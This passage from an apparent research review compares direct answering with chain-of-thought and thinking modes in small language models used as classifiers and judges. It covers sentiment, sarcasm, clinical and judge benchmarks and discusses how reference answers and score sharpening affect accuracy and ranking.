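| Qwen3-8B | 98.2 → 97.7 | 71.1 → 77.9 | 35.8 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.5 → 98.2 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 36.1 → 42.6 |

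On film reviews, thinking changes the score by between -0.9 and +1.6 points, with an average close to zero. The two larger models with a thinking switch, Magistral-24B and Qwen3-32B, gained 2.1 and 0.5 points. Thinking makes little difference here, and it has little room to help because the direct scores are already between 95 and 98. The five-label results vary far more, in both directions. Within a single model, the claim that reasoning becomes steadily more useful as the number of labels increases holds only loosely, because thinking lowered the score more often on five labels than on two.

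Huang and Wang also read the models' outputs and attribute the losses to what they call over-deliberation. When a review was clearly positive, thinking models often produced a counterpoint, such as a weak subplot, and this occasionally flipped the verdict. Separating disappointment from sadness, by contrast, does require weighing small cues. The explanation is plausible, but Huang and Wang don't count the flipped verdicts. Since scores barely changed when thinking was switched on, it must have corrected about as many verdicts on film reviews as it spoiled.

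#### A gap that a few failed runs could explain

The averages over all configurations look worse for reasoning. On film reviews, Huang and Wang report a mean F1 of 91.5 for direct answering and 86.7 for reasoning, a gap of 4.8 points. The standard deviations are 20.8 and 25.7, which is very wide for scores that mostly lie in the nineties. Since no configuration scored above 99.3, at least one on each side must have scored below about 37 to produce these means and standard deviations.

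If the successful runs scored around 97, the figures would fit roughly five collapsed runs out of 84 for direct answering and a dozen out of 84 for reasoning. The collapses must have happened with examples in the prompt, because Huang and Wang list every score for prompts without examples, and the lowest is R1's 78.0. A prompt containing up to 50 film reviews may have been too long for some models, or may have led them to answer in a format that the software could not read. Reasoning models seem to have failed this way more often, which is a practical reason for caution. But these failures are not evidence that they judged the reviews less well, so the 4.8-point gap does not measure how much reasoning harms sentiment classification.

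The gain from examples is nevertheless this study's best argument for direct answering. On product reviews, Qwen3-8B without thinking rose from 71.1 to 84.5 at its best number of examples, while thinking alone took it to 77.9. Choosing the best of seven settings inflates the scores with examples a little, but not enough to explain a difference of that size. With both thinking and examples, the model reached 84.8, so thinking adds almost nothing for someone who has a few dozen labelled reviews.

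### Irony and sarcasm

Irony is a harder test of the recognition view, because the words often suggest the wrong label. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with several kinds of reasoning on five datasets, three of them binary. SST-2 has 872 sentences from film reviews, the SemEval-2018 set has 784 tweets labelled ironic or not, and iSarcasmEval has 1,400 tweets labelled sarcastic or not. The prompt contained only the text and the label names, and the chain-of-thought version added "Let's think step by step". The table shows macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

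| Model | Review sentences, direct → chain | Irony, direct → chain | Sarcasm, direct → chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 91.0 → 91.1 | 40.4 → 60.1 | 28.6 → 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.2 → 90.9 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 62.1 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9 → 90.6 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 32.0 → 53.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (size undisclosed) | 92.8 → 93.3 | 66.7 → 65.9 | 51.7 → 52.0 |

The result on film reviews also held for the review sentences. Three models' scores changed by half a point or less, while Qwen3-8B lost 2.3 points of macro-F1 but only 1.5 points of accuracy. The more elaborate tree-of-thought prompting, in which a model explores several branches of reasoning and picks the most promising, lowered all four models' scores by 7 to 11 points on the same sentences. This is the best evidence in the study that a small model can deliberate too much about an easy label.

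On irony, the same prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about eight points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 22. Guo and colleagues take the large gains as a sign that reasoning helps with implicit meaning. Their example is "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers", which a model first called non-ironic and then, after a chain of thought, ironic. The direct scores give a reason to doubt this interpretation, however. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-8B was right on 49.1% of the irony tweets and 32.1% of the sarcasm tweets, and Gemma-3-4B on 46.7% and 28.6%. The sarcasm scores are far below chance, which can only happen if a model leans heavily towards the wrong answer.

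#### How often each model says "sarcastic"

This lean is easier to see in accuracy scores when the classes are unbalanced. The English test set of iSarcasmEval has 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 others, according to *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024) and *SarcasmBench* (2024). Always answering "not sarcastic" would give 85.7% accuracy, and always answering "sarcastic" would give 14.3%.

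With these class sizes, a model's accuracy and macro-F1 together nearly determine how many tweets of each kind it flagged. The table gives these counts, calculated from Guo and colleagues' scores and rounded to the nearest ten. The calculation assumes that every response contained a valid label.

| Model | Answer | Sarcastic tweets flagged (of 200) | Other tweets flagged (of 1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
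| Gemma-3-4B | direct | 200 | 1,000 |
| | with a chain | 190 | 690 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct | 200 | 950 |
| | with a chain | 170 | 550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct | 100 | 210 |
| | with a chain | 190 | 610 |

Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B labelled more than four in five tweets sarcastic when they answered directly, and fewer when they reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B went from about a fifth when answering directly to more than half after reasoning. Much of the apparent gain in Qwen's understanding and the apparent loss in Llama's is therefore a change in how readily each model applies the label. An operator might get the same change from Qwen3-8B without reasoning by requiring a higher probability before accepting "sarcastic" as the answer.

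Reasoning may still have helped the models tell sarcastic tweets from others. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on sarcastic tweets and its accuracy on the others, rises by roughly 6 to 11 points with chain-of-thought for all three models, including Llama, which lost ten points of macro-F1. But balanced accuracy also depends on how readily a model labels a tweet sarcastic. To tell whether reasoning improved the models' ability to recognize sarcasm or only changed how often they predicted it, Guo and colleagues would have to compare the two modes at the same false positive rate.

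Labelled examples also correct part of the habit, but on irony they did not replace reasoning as they did on product reviews. With four examples, Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 on irony rose from 44.0 to 60.7 when it answered directly and from 66.1 to 78.2 when it used chain-of-thought. On the review sentences, direct answering stayed about a point ahead. The irony results therefore don't support always having small models label text directly, at least for Qwen3-8B.

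The sarcasm set also limits what either method can achieve. The people who wrote the tweets labeled them, so a model has to guess what the writer meant, which the text alone may not reveal. The most accurate English system cited in *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language*, an ensemble of 15 models with additional training data from three other sarcasm datasets, reached an F1 of only 0.605.

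### Clinical notes and contracts

The largest study to find that chain-of-thought prompting lowers scores used medical text. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using patient records, case reports and online consultations. They compared a prompt for only the answer with a prompt to solve the task step by step first. The step-by-step prompt lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%), and the other 13 gained at most 2.2 points.

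Wu and colleagues suggest that long chains give errors more chances to enter. On four large models, they compared both prompts on the same items and found that the loss grew with the length of the chain. This is stronger evidence than the fact that long chains are often wrong, since hard items also produce long chains. When a clinical expert reviewed some of the outputs, one recurring error was to treat a condition from the patient's past as current. In these cases, the chain introduces a false fact that the answer then depends on, rather than just raising doubts about a correct reading.

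For small models, however, the results depend on whether the reasoning comes from a prompt or from a thinking mode. With thinking off, the step-by-step prompt changed the scores of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by -2.2 to +1.4 points. Turning thinking mode on with the direct prompt raised the score at each of these sizes by roughly three to six points. Qwen3-8B scored 33.9 when answering directly, 33.3 with the step-by-step prompt and 40.0 in thinking mode. The "chain of thought" in the paper's title refers to the prompted kind, so the study is not evidence against thinking modes.

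The difference may come from Qwen3's training in thinking mode. Unreadable answers may also explain some of the reported loss. In one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time with a chain, which implies that others did so less often. The scores also average over labelling, extraction, question answering and summarisation, so the benefit from thinking mode and the harm from prompted chains may not apply to clinical labels in particular.

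*ContractEval* (2025) tested whether models could find the clauses in commercial contracts that bear on a given legal risk. Thinking mode lowered F1 for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, although it often increased the overlap between the text they picked out and the correct passage. The suggested reason is that thinking led the models to include irrelevant clauses. This resembles over-deliberation about sentiment, where a model that thinks longer finds more details that might be relevant. But the models were marking passages, and a yes/no question about a single clause might give a different result.

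### When the criteria are clear

If a chain of thought mostly changes a model's threshold between labels, then telling the model what threshold to use should make the chain less useful. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested something close to this. GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 5, with or without a description of what each grade means and with or without a reference answer. The table shows the correlation between its grades, averaged over five samples, and those of human graders.

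| What the judge received | Direct grade | Grade after a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Grade descriptions and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Grade descriptions only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

With neither aid, reasoning improved the correlation by 0.065. Once the judge had the grade descriptions, reasoning made no difference. The descriptions alone improved the direct judge far more than reasoning improved the judge with neither aid. One reason may be that the judge uses a chain of thought partly to work out what the grader wants, which is unnecessary if the prompt already explains it.

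This result supports direct answering in small models only by analogy, because GPT-4o is not a small model and a grade from 1 to 5 is not a binary label. On RewardBench, rubrics could replace thinking in Safety but not in Reasoning, and sarcasm detection could resemble either category. Guo and colleagues did not give their models a definition of sarcasm, and trying one would take much less compute than generating a chain of thought for every tweet.

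## The case for choosing by task: when a verdict has to be worked out

The value of thinking may depend on how much of the verdict the judge has to work out, which would explain why thinking can add 19 points on programs and mathematical solutions but nothing on film reviews. On this view, thinking helps when the judge must calculate or check something that the prompt does not already contain. If the judge can see the answer at once, thinking only uses up tokens and gives the model a chance to abandon a correct verdict.

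Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct support for choosing by task, using judges that compare two answers. *SLMJury*, which had judges check one solution at a time, found almost the reverse for mathematics. Anyone who argues for choosing by task has to explain both results.

### Where the gains fall

Thinking raised the overall accuracy of all three Qwen3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

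| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | +5.7 |

They then used RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench to compare each subject's gain in accuracy with the extra tokens that thinking used. On all three benchmarks, accuracy rose most in mathematics and coding, both in total and per extra token. It rose little in safety and knowledge, and in some cases thinking lowered it.

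A benchmark's average gain therefore depends on its mix of subjects, and the three differ a great deal.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Maths and coding | Knowledge or factuality | Safety | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 48% | 0% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 620 | 26% | 50% | 0% | 24% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,763 | 10% | 27% | 26% | 37% |

If a judge improved only on mathematics and code, its overall score would therefore rise much more on RewardBench than on RewardBench 2. The mix of tasks may be one reason these overall gains are smaller than the ten points Jayarao and colleagues found. The prompt is probably another, since it let the judge write a short explanation even with thinking off.

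However, the subject is only a rough guide to how much work a verdict takes. Zhang and colleagues merge RewardBench's Chat and Chat Hard categories, which hides a large difference between them. Nearly all of the gain that Jayarao and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B on these two categories came from Chat Hard, which contains little mathematics but often requires the judge to compare each answer closely with the request. Subramanian's 12.7-point gain on RewardBench 2 is also hard to explain by subject alone. Mathematics makes up about a tenth of that benchmark, so if the 300 sampled items had the usual mix, mathematics could account for at most about 10 points of the gain.

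### Three verdicts, with and without thinking

Zhang and colleagues also read individual verdicts and found three recurring patterns: thinking helps when the judge must verify something, is redundant when the better answer is obvious, and hurts when it brings in irrelevant considerations. They give an example of each.

The example of verification is a JudgeBench question that depends on how many times 7 divides 50! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50). Without thinking, the judge preferred answer B for its more detailed explanation, although B had miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking, the judge did the calculation itself, got 7 + 1 = 8, found that B's count was too low and correctly chose A.

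The redundant case comes from another benchmark, RM-Bench. One answer attributes the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge chose iron oxide in both modes. A model that knows this fact has nothing to work out, and one that doesn't know it is unlikely to deduce it.

The case where thinking did harm is a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The direct judge correctly chose answer B. The thinking judge criticized B for not explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and chose A.

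The main problem in this last example may be a factual error rather than irrelevant considerations. The thinking judge reasoned from the false premise that option I was the right answer to the medical question, while B had picked option D. The direct judge also failed to identify the answer. It treated D, G and I as all correct and preferred B for its detail and for committing to a single option, so its verdict was right partly by luck. As with the legal questions, thinking cannot supply a missing fact and may build on a wrong one, which would explain why it helps so little on knowledge questions.

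### The opposite result for mathematics

*SLMJury* uses eight datasets. Three are mathematical: GSM8K (school problems), GSM-Plus (altered versions of the GSM8K problems) and MATH (competition problems). Two, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, contain science questions. The other three, which the researchers call general reasoning, are HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

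Every judge received a reference answer along with the solution. A program determined the right verdict by comparing the solver's final answer with the dataset's. The judge had 10 tokens for a one-word verdict in the quick setting and up to 8,192 tokens in the reasoning setting.

Eight of the 13 judges that ran in both settings did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general reasoning with the longer budget. The researchers conclude that the structure of the task, not the judge's capability, determines which setting works better.

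Only four of the 13 judges belong to both groups of eight, though, with higher average scores from quick verdicts on the mathematical datasets and from reasoning on the general ones. Another four did better with quick verdicts on both, four did better with reasoning on both, and one did better with reasoning on mathematics and quick verdicts on general questions. The judge therefore matters at least as much as the task here.

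Qwen3-4B is one of the four models that fit the pattern, and it had the study's most striking result, a gain of 23 points on WinoGrande. The second column below shows the approximate accuracy of a judge that approves every solution, calculated from the solvers' scores.

| Dataset | Approve everything | Quick verdict | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | -0.4 |
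| GSM-Plus | 69.7% | 97.7% | 91.6% | -6.2 |
| MATH | 63.4% | 93.8% | 92.7% | -1.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.1% | 83.1% | 87.8% | +4.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.7% | 83.9% | 88.0% | +4.1 |
| HellaSwag | 61.4% | 76.6% | 79.4% | +2.8 |
| WinoGrande | 73.0% | 71.4% | 94.6% | +23.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.2% | 76.5% | 85.5% | +9.0 |

*SLMJury* attributes the WinoGrande gain to the difficulty of resolving a pronoun in ten tokens. But the prompt contained the correct option, so the judge only had to find which option the solver had chosen and compare the two. That can still take a step or two if, for example, the response ends with a person's name and the reference is a letter.

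The low quick score also looks like a quirk of Qwen3-4B. With quick verdicts on WinoGrande, Qwen3-1.7B, less than half the size, scored 85.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 93.8%. Thinking added only 4.5 and 0.5 points to those scores. The prompt may have suited Qwen3-4B badly, since adding any of the six personas raised its quick accuracy over all eight datasets from 87.6% to between 88.4% and 89.7%, compared with 87.8% for thinking. The 23-point gain on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that general questions need reasoning.

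The reference labels on the multiple-choice datasets may be unreliable too. With reasoning, the best judges from different families all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HellaSwag and between 87.2% and 88.1% on ARC-Easy. Judges that already have the correct letter should not fail on a fifth of the HellaSwag items, especially not all at nearly the same rate. *SLMJury* takes the low HellaSwag scores as a sign that the questions demand common sense, but the likelier cause is that the program sometimes misread which option the solver had chosen. According to one description, it took the first letter from A to D in the response, so it would misread a solver that discussed option A before settling on C. Such errors would limit every judge's score and could hide part of any difference between the two settings.

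### One problem, with and without the answer

The results on mathematics are harder to dismiss, and they conflict with the RewardBench results. Thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 19 points on RewardBench's Reasoning category but lowered it on all three mathematical datasets here. Both results come from the same model, so the difference must come from the set-up.

The reference answer is an obvious candidate, and the problem about 7 and 50! shows how much it changes the judge's job. Suppose one solver counts the seven multiples of 7 up to 50 and answers 7, forgetting that 49 has two factors of 7. Another divides 50 by 7, gets about 7.1, rounds up for no good reason and answers 8.

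| Solver's answer | Judge has the reference, 8 | Judge has no reference | Correct verdict under the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, from a plausible count | Compares 7 with 8 and rejects it | Must notice that 49 counts twice, get 8 and reject the 7 | Incorrect |
| 8, from invalid rounding | Compares 8 with 8 and approves it | Must work out 8, then decide whether the bad working matters | Correct |

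With the reference, a judge can reach both verdicts without doing any mathematics, so a ten-token budget is enough and thinking adds almost nothing. Without it, the judge has to solve the problem, or at least find the missing factor in a solution that reads well.

The second solver's invalid rounding points to another possible explanation. The answer key scores only the final answer, so a judge that rejects the rounding loses a point even though its criticism is sensible. If thinking judges examine the working more closely, the scoring could penalise them for being careful.

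### Evidence that the reference replaces thinking

Small judges are much more accurate when they have a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 solutions to 1,000 questions, more than half of them mathematical. Each question had one correct and one incorrect solution, so approving everything would score 50%. With the reference answer, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B scored 81.1%, 92.0% and 94.0%. Without it, each scored about 18 or 19 points lower. Thinking therefore has plenty of room to help a judge that has no reference, but these results do not show that it would recover the loss.

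Testing that requires varying the reference and the thinking in the same experiment. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did this, though on a different task. Its judges checked the values that an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the ID of a rental car. The reference was a short text giving the expected value and its source, written by a model that was given the full history but not the agent's proposed value. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, which is above the small range. The measure is AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

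| | No reference | With reference | Effect of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 85.45 | 96.01 | +10.56 |
| Thinking on | 90.27 | 94.74 | +4.47 |
| Effect of thinking | +4.82 | -1.26 | |

Thinking helped the judge when it had no reference and slightly hurt it when it had one, as the reference explanation predicts. The confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero.

Thinking was still useful, but the model that wrote the reference, also Qwen3.8-27B with thinking on, had already done it. In a related test, where the judge saw a shortened history, turning off thinking for the writer reduced the judge's AUROC from 95.09 to 88.18. The judge can skip working out the expected value only if that value is already in its prompt. In *SLMJury*, the people who built the datasets had worked it out.

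Ma and colleagues also showed that judges rely on the reference even when it is wrong. On two of their benchmarks, they replaced the correct value in the references with a wrong one. The share of correct values accepted by four judges, including Qwen3-8B, then fell by 15 to 57 percentage points. All four gave direct scores, so the result doesn't show whether thinking would have helped. But it suggests that a judge with a reference mostly compares answers against it instead of solving the problem again, which is efficient as long as the reference is correct.

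*CoVerRL* (2026) gives some evidence that thinking helps a small model check mathematics. The method trains a model to solve problems and check its own solutions without correct answers. When the researchers turned off thinking during checking for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to a bare verdict within 100 training steps. Its checking accuracy on 500 MATH problems stayed well below that of the version with thinking. Because the two versions were trained with and without thinking, some of the gap may come from what the version without thinking failed to learn.

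### A result that doesn't fit

*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from thinking when small judges checked mathematics without a reference answer. This suggests that whether judges have a reference doesn't fully explain when thinking helps. The judges had to decide whether single answers to MATH problems were correct. The table compares the standard Qwen3 judges with those the study labels "Reasoning".

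| Model | Algebra, standard → reasoning | Number theory | Counting and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2% → 64.7% | 73.8% → 70.0% | 74.4% → 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 59.0% | 63.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8% → 64.7% | 69.2% → 70.8% | 71.1% → 72.2% |

The nine changes average about zero. This is partly because the prompt asked every judge to give its reasoning, so the standard judges were not answering directly. The sets are also small. The percentages suggest they have about 190, 130 and 180 items, so the largest change, 6.1 points in number theory, comes from only eight verdicts.

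Still, the reasoning judges did surprisingly badly on algebra. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B caught only 32% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the standard version, and both approved most answers. On RewardBench, however, Qwen3-4B with thinking was right on 96% of the Reasoning pairs.

This points to a difference unrelated to references. RewardBench shows the judge two answers, while Bi and colleagues show it one. If the two answers are 7 and 8, at least one must be wrong, and the judge can check the point where the solutions diverge. It also has to choose, so it cannot approve both. A judge shown only the 7, with a fluent explanation, gets no such sign of an error. Thinking may therefore help more in pairwise judging. The problems also differ, since more than two thirds of RewardBench's Reasoning category is code and *SLMJury* includes none.

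### Do thinking judges lose points for being careful?

There is less support for the idea that thinking judges reject correct answers because the solver's working is faulty. The full prompts in *SLMJury* tell both quick and thinking judges to focus only on the final answer, and the reasoning prompt also tells them to ignore the steps in the solver's solution. The paper mentions the final-answer instruction when it describes the quick setting, which makes it look as if only the quick judges received it.

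A judge can disregard an instruction, but most of the reported errors come from trusting the solver too much. Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.5 points on GSM-Plus when it reasoned. According to the researchers, its errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer, where the judge accepted the solver's plausible argument and approved the result. The researchers describe this pattern for only one judge and don't count the errors, so other judges may behave differently. Phi-4-mini did reject correct answers when it reasoned as a strict reviewer, but its prompt for that persona called for severity.

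Neither explanation fully accounts for the losses on GSM-Plus. A reference can make thinking unnecessary, but that alone should reduce the gain to zero, not cause a loss. Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B and Phi-4 lost at most 2.4 points on GSM8K and MATH, but between 4.4 and 6.7 on GSM-Plus. Difficulty is an unlikely cause, because MATH is harder. Random sampling is also unlikely, because Phi-4 reasoned at temperature zero and lost the most of the four.

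One possibility is that the GSM-Plus key has wrong or debatable answers to some of the altered questions. A judge that only compares would still agree with the key, while one that solves the problem again might go by its own result and reject an answer that the key counts as correct. Nobody has tested this, but an easy check would be to count how many of the additional errors are rejections and read a sample of them.

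### How to separate the explanations

*SLMJury* leaves reference-free judging to future work, but an experiment using mostly existing material would settle most of the question. The solutions in *VerifyBench* suit it because people have checked the labels and half of the solutions are wrong. Researchers could run Qwen3-4B on the 1,098 mathematical solutions with and without the reference, each with thinking on and off. The wording and sampling temperature should stay the same throughout, and with thinking off, the judge should give only a verdict. If the reference explains the conflict, thinking should help a great deal without the reference and hardly at all with it. The standard error of each accuracy would be about one point, small enough to detect an effect like the one on RewardBench.

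The same data could test the pairwise explanation, since every question has one correct and one incorrect solution. If thinking helps much more when the judge sees both solutions than when it sees only one, part of the gain on RewardBench comes from the pairwise format.

To test for excessive strictness, people would first mark the solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, such as the one that rounded 7.1 up to 8. The judges would then assess the solutions with and without the instruction to ignore the working. If thinking judges score lower because they are too strict, their extra errors should be rejections of the marked solutions, and most of those errors should disappear with the instruction.

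## How reasoning changes the model's confidence

Some operators need only the judge's verdict, but those who screen messages or sort search results also need a score that ranks stronger cases above weaker ones. Reasoning can improve the verdict but make the score less useful for ranking. After a model writes a chain of thought, its token-probability score is usually very close to 0 or 1. This effect is called score sharpening or, in some papers, polarization.

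### From many possible chains to one

Before a model starts to reason about a message, it could write many different chains of thought, and they may not all reach the same verdict. If x is the message, z a chain and y a verdict such as "unsafe", the overall probability that the model ends on y is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum covers every possible chain, weighting the probability of the verdict after each chain, p(y | x, z), by the probability that the model writes that chain, p(z | x). When a model writes only one chain before its verdict, the score is a single p(y | x, z) and doesn't reflect any disagreement between chains.

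Suppose one message is an explicit threat and another is a remark that may be a joke.

| | Explicit threat | Possible joke |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chains that conclude "unsafe" | 95% | 60% |
| Score for "unsafe" after such a chain | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Score for "unsafe" after a chain that concludes "safe" | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average score over all chains | 0.94 | 0.60 |

On average, the threat scores well above the joke. But if the model writes one chain per message, the threat scores higher only 38% of the time. The two scores tie 59% of the time, usually at 0.99, and the joke scores higher in the remaining 3%.

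Averaging the scores from several sampled chains restores most of the ranking. With eight chains per message, the threat ranks first 94% of the time, but the model generates eight times as much text. Halving the remaining random error would take four times as many chains. In this example, an average of eight can also take only nine values, which gives the operator few thresholds to choose from if false alarms must stay below 1%.

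The formula is exact for a model that reasons, but it is an idealisation for a model that answers directly, which does not run through the chains it might have written. The direct score resembles the average over those chains only if the model has learned how often messages of this kind turn out to be unsafe. On a problem such as how many times 7 divides 50!, nearly every chain might reach the right answer while the direct score is close to a guess, so the sharp score after reasoning is an improvement.

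Sharpening also does no harm to a ranking if it preserves the order. If reasoning moved the joke from 0.60 to 0.990 and the threat from 0.94 to 0.999, the operator could still separate them with a threshold of 0.995. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) makes a related distinction between overconfidence, where scores are too high, and polarization, where the distribution of scores collapses. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling stretch or squeeze the scores, which can reduce overconfidence but cannot restore a lost order. The ranking therefore depends on whether small differences near 0 and 1 still reflect the strength of the case.

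### The verdict follows the chain

A small model's final confidence seems to reflect mainly what its chain of thought concluded. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 responses per item from Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On one of its two tasks, labeling prompts safe or unsafe, the models gave their final verdict a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.8% of responses, whether or not the verdict was correct. The 4B model was right on 74.1% of these items, but its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 98%.

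Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning about one prompt with its reasoning about another prompt that had received the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict again had a probability close to 1. If the model were reassessing the prompt when it gave its verdict, reasoning about a different prompt should at least have lowered that probability. They conclude that the model produces the verdict word only by extracting the decision from the reasoning.

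A test on models that answer questions about images found a similar effect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-VL-8B on one set of open questions, the confidence scored 0.498 without a chain of thought and 0.141 with one. Masking every mention of the final answer in the chain and recomputing the confidence raised the score to 0.475, while masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. The answer was the same in all three versions with a chain, so much of the drop came from having the answer already in the text.

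Agreement among ten sampled answers held up better under chain-of-thought prompting, becoming a more useful signal of confidence on three of the four datasets. Its score rose from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual mathematics, but fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on the fourth dataset, which involved identifying pet breeds. Sampling therefore helps most where different chains disagree about hard items.

Reasoning pushes scores toward the extremes more in some models than in others. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* reports that on long scientific answers, the scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 polarized less than those of gpt-oss and Magistral, perhaps because their chains compare several options. This is consistent with the results of Yaldiz and colleagues, since a chain can compare both sides and still end with a firm conclusion. Because models differ, an operator should check the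 scores for the particular model and task before relying on them.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how much sharpening harms a judge's performance. The tests covered GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B (a model specialised in judging) on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a smaller set of human preferences. In the main set-up, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the higher-scoring answer won.

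A judge's score is usually taken to be the number with the highest probability, but it can also be calculated as the mean of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge scores two answers, and 7 is the most likely score for both, with a probability of 0.5. For the first answer, 8 has a probability of 0.4 and 6 has 0.1. For the second, 8 has 0.1 and 6 has 0.4. The most likely scores tie at 7, but the means are 7.3 and 6.7.

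The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. In the last column, the judge saw both answers and chose one outright. The study summed the judge's probabilities over both orders.

| Judge | Most likely score, direct → chain | Mean score, direct → chain | Outright choice, direct → chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 85.1 | 88.0 → 87.4 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 69.6 | 79.3 → 72.7 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
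| Mistral-7B | 62.7 → 60.4 | 72.1 → 63.8 | 59.1 → 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 → 64.3 | 75.2 → 64.6 | 48.8 → 69.7 |

Using the mean score instead of the most likely score raised Llama's direct accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. Breaking ties accounts for about 6.7 of those 7.1 points. The two answers had the same most likely score on 35% of pairs, and each tie counts as half right. The mean picked the better answer on 69% of those pairs.

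After a chain of thought, using the mean added only 3.1 points for Llama and 0.3 for Prometheus. The spread of Llama's scores was also about 40% smaller after a chain, which is consistent with sharpening. When the study used the mean, direct scoring beat chain-of-thought in 30 of 40 cases across the settings in which judges gave scores. These cases are not independent, because they are categories of the same two benchmarks with the same four judges. Still, direct scoring had a large advantage for all three small judges, 6.6 to 10.6 points, when they scored the answers separately.

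The exception is picking the better of two answers without scoring them, where all three small judges did better with a chain of thought. On MT-Bench, Prometheus scored 75.4% with one and 33.4% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers in one step is too hard for a small judge, so the reasoning helps more than losing information from the score hurts. When the judges saw both answers but scored each one, they mostly didn't need a chain of thought, perhaps because scoring the answers one after the other already breaks the comparison into steps.

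The exception helps reconcile these results with the gains from thinking. Jayarao and colleagues also had small judges choose between two answers, and their direct judge lost much of its accuracy on Reasoning because its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Adding up probabilities over both orders can recover some of that accuracy, because a strong preference in one order then outweighs a weak one in the other. This method raised Llama's direct accuracy from 58.9% to 68.6%. But chain-of-thought was still 5.6 points ahead overall and 13.7 points ahead on Reasoning, so reading the verdict better probably narrows the gap without closing it.

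A stronger baseline for the thinking judge would be the same model scoring each answer separately and directly, using the mean. On the Reasoning category, Llama scored 81.9% this way, compared with 78.3% when it wrote a chain of thought and chose between the answers. The baseline is worth testing on Qwen3 because the Llama result may not carry over. Wang and colleagues asked for only a brief explanation, tried one prompt per setting, did not average over several chains, and tested no judges in a thinking mode. Their comparison shows that a short prompted explanation can do a small judge more harm than good, but long, trained reasoning could still help enough to outweigh the loss of detail in the score.

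More recently, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also supports using the mean. It found that scores based on the whole distribution usually beat the single most likely score, but the best range of scores, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 9, varied with the judge and the dataset.

### Putting search results in order

Search needs more finely graded scores, because many passages are partly relevant. A search engine typically fetches about a hundred passages, and a second model, the reranker, judges each one "true" (relevant) or "false" and sorts them by the probability of "true". The usual measure of ranking quality is NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten and equals 100 for a perfect order.

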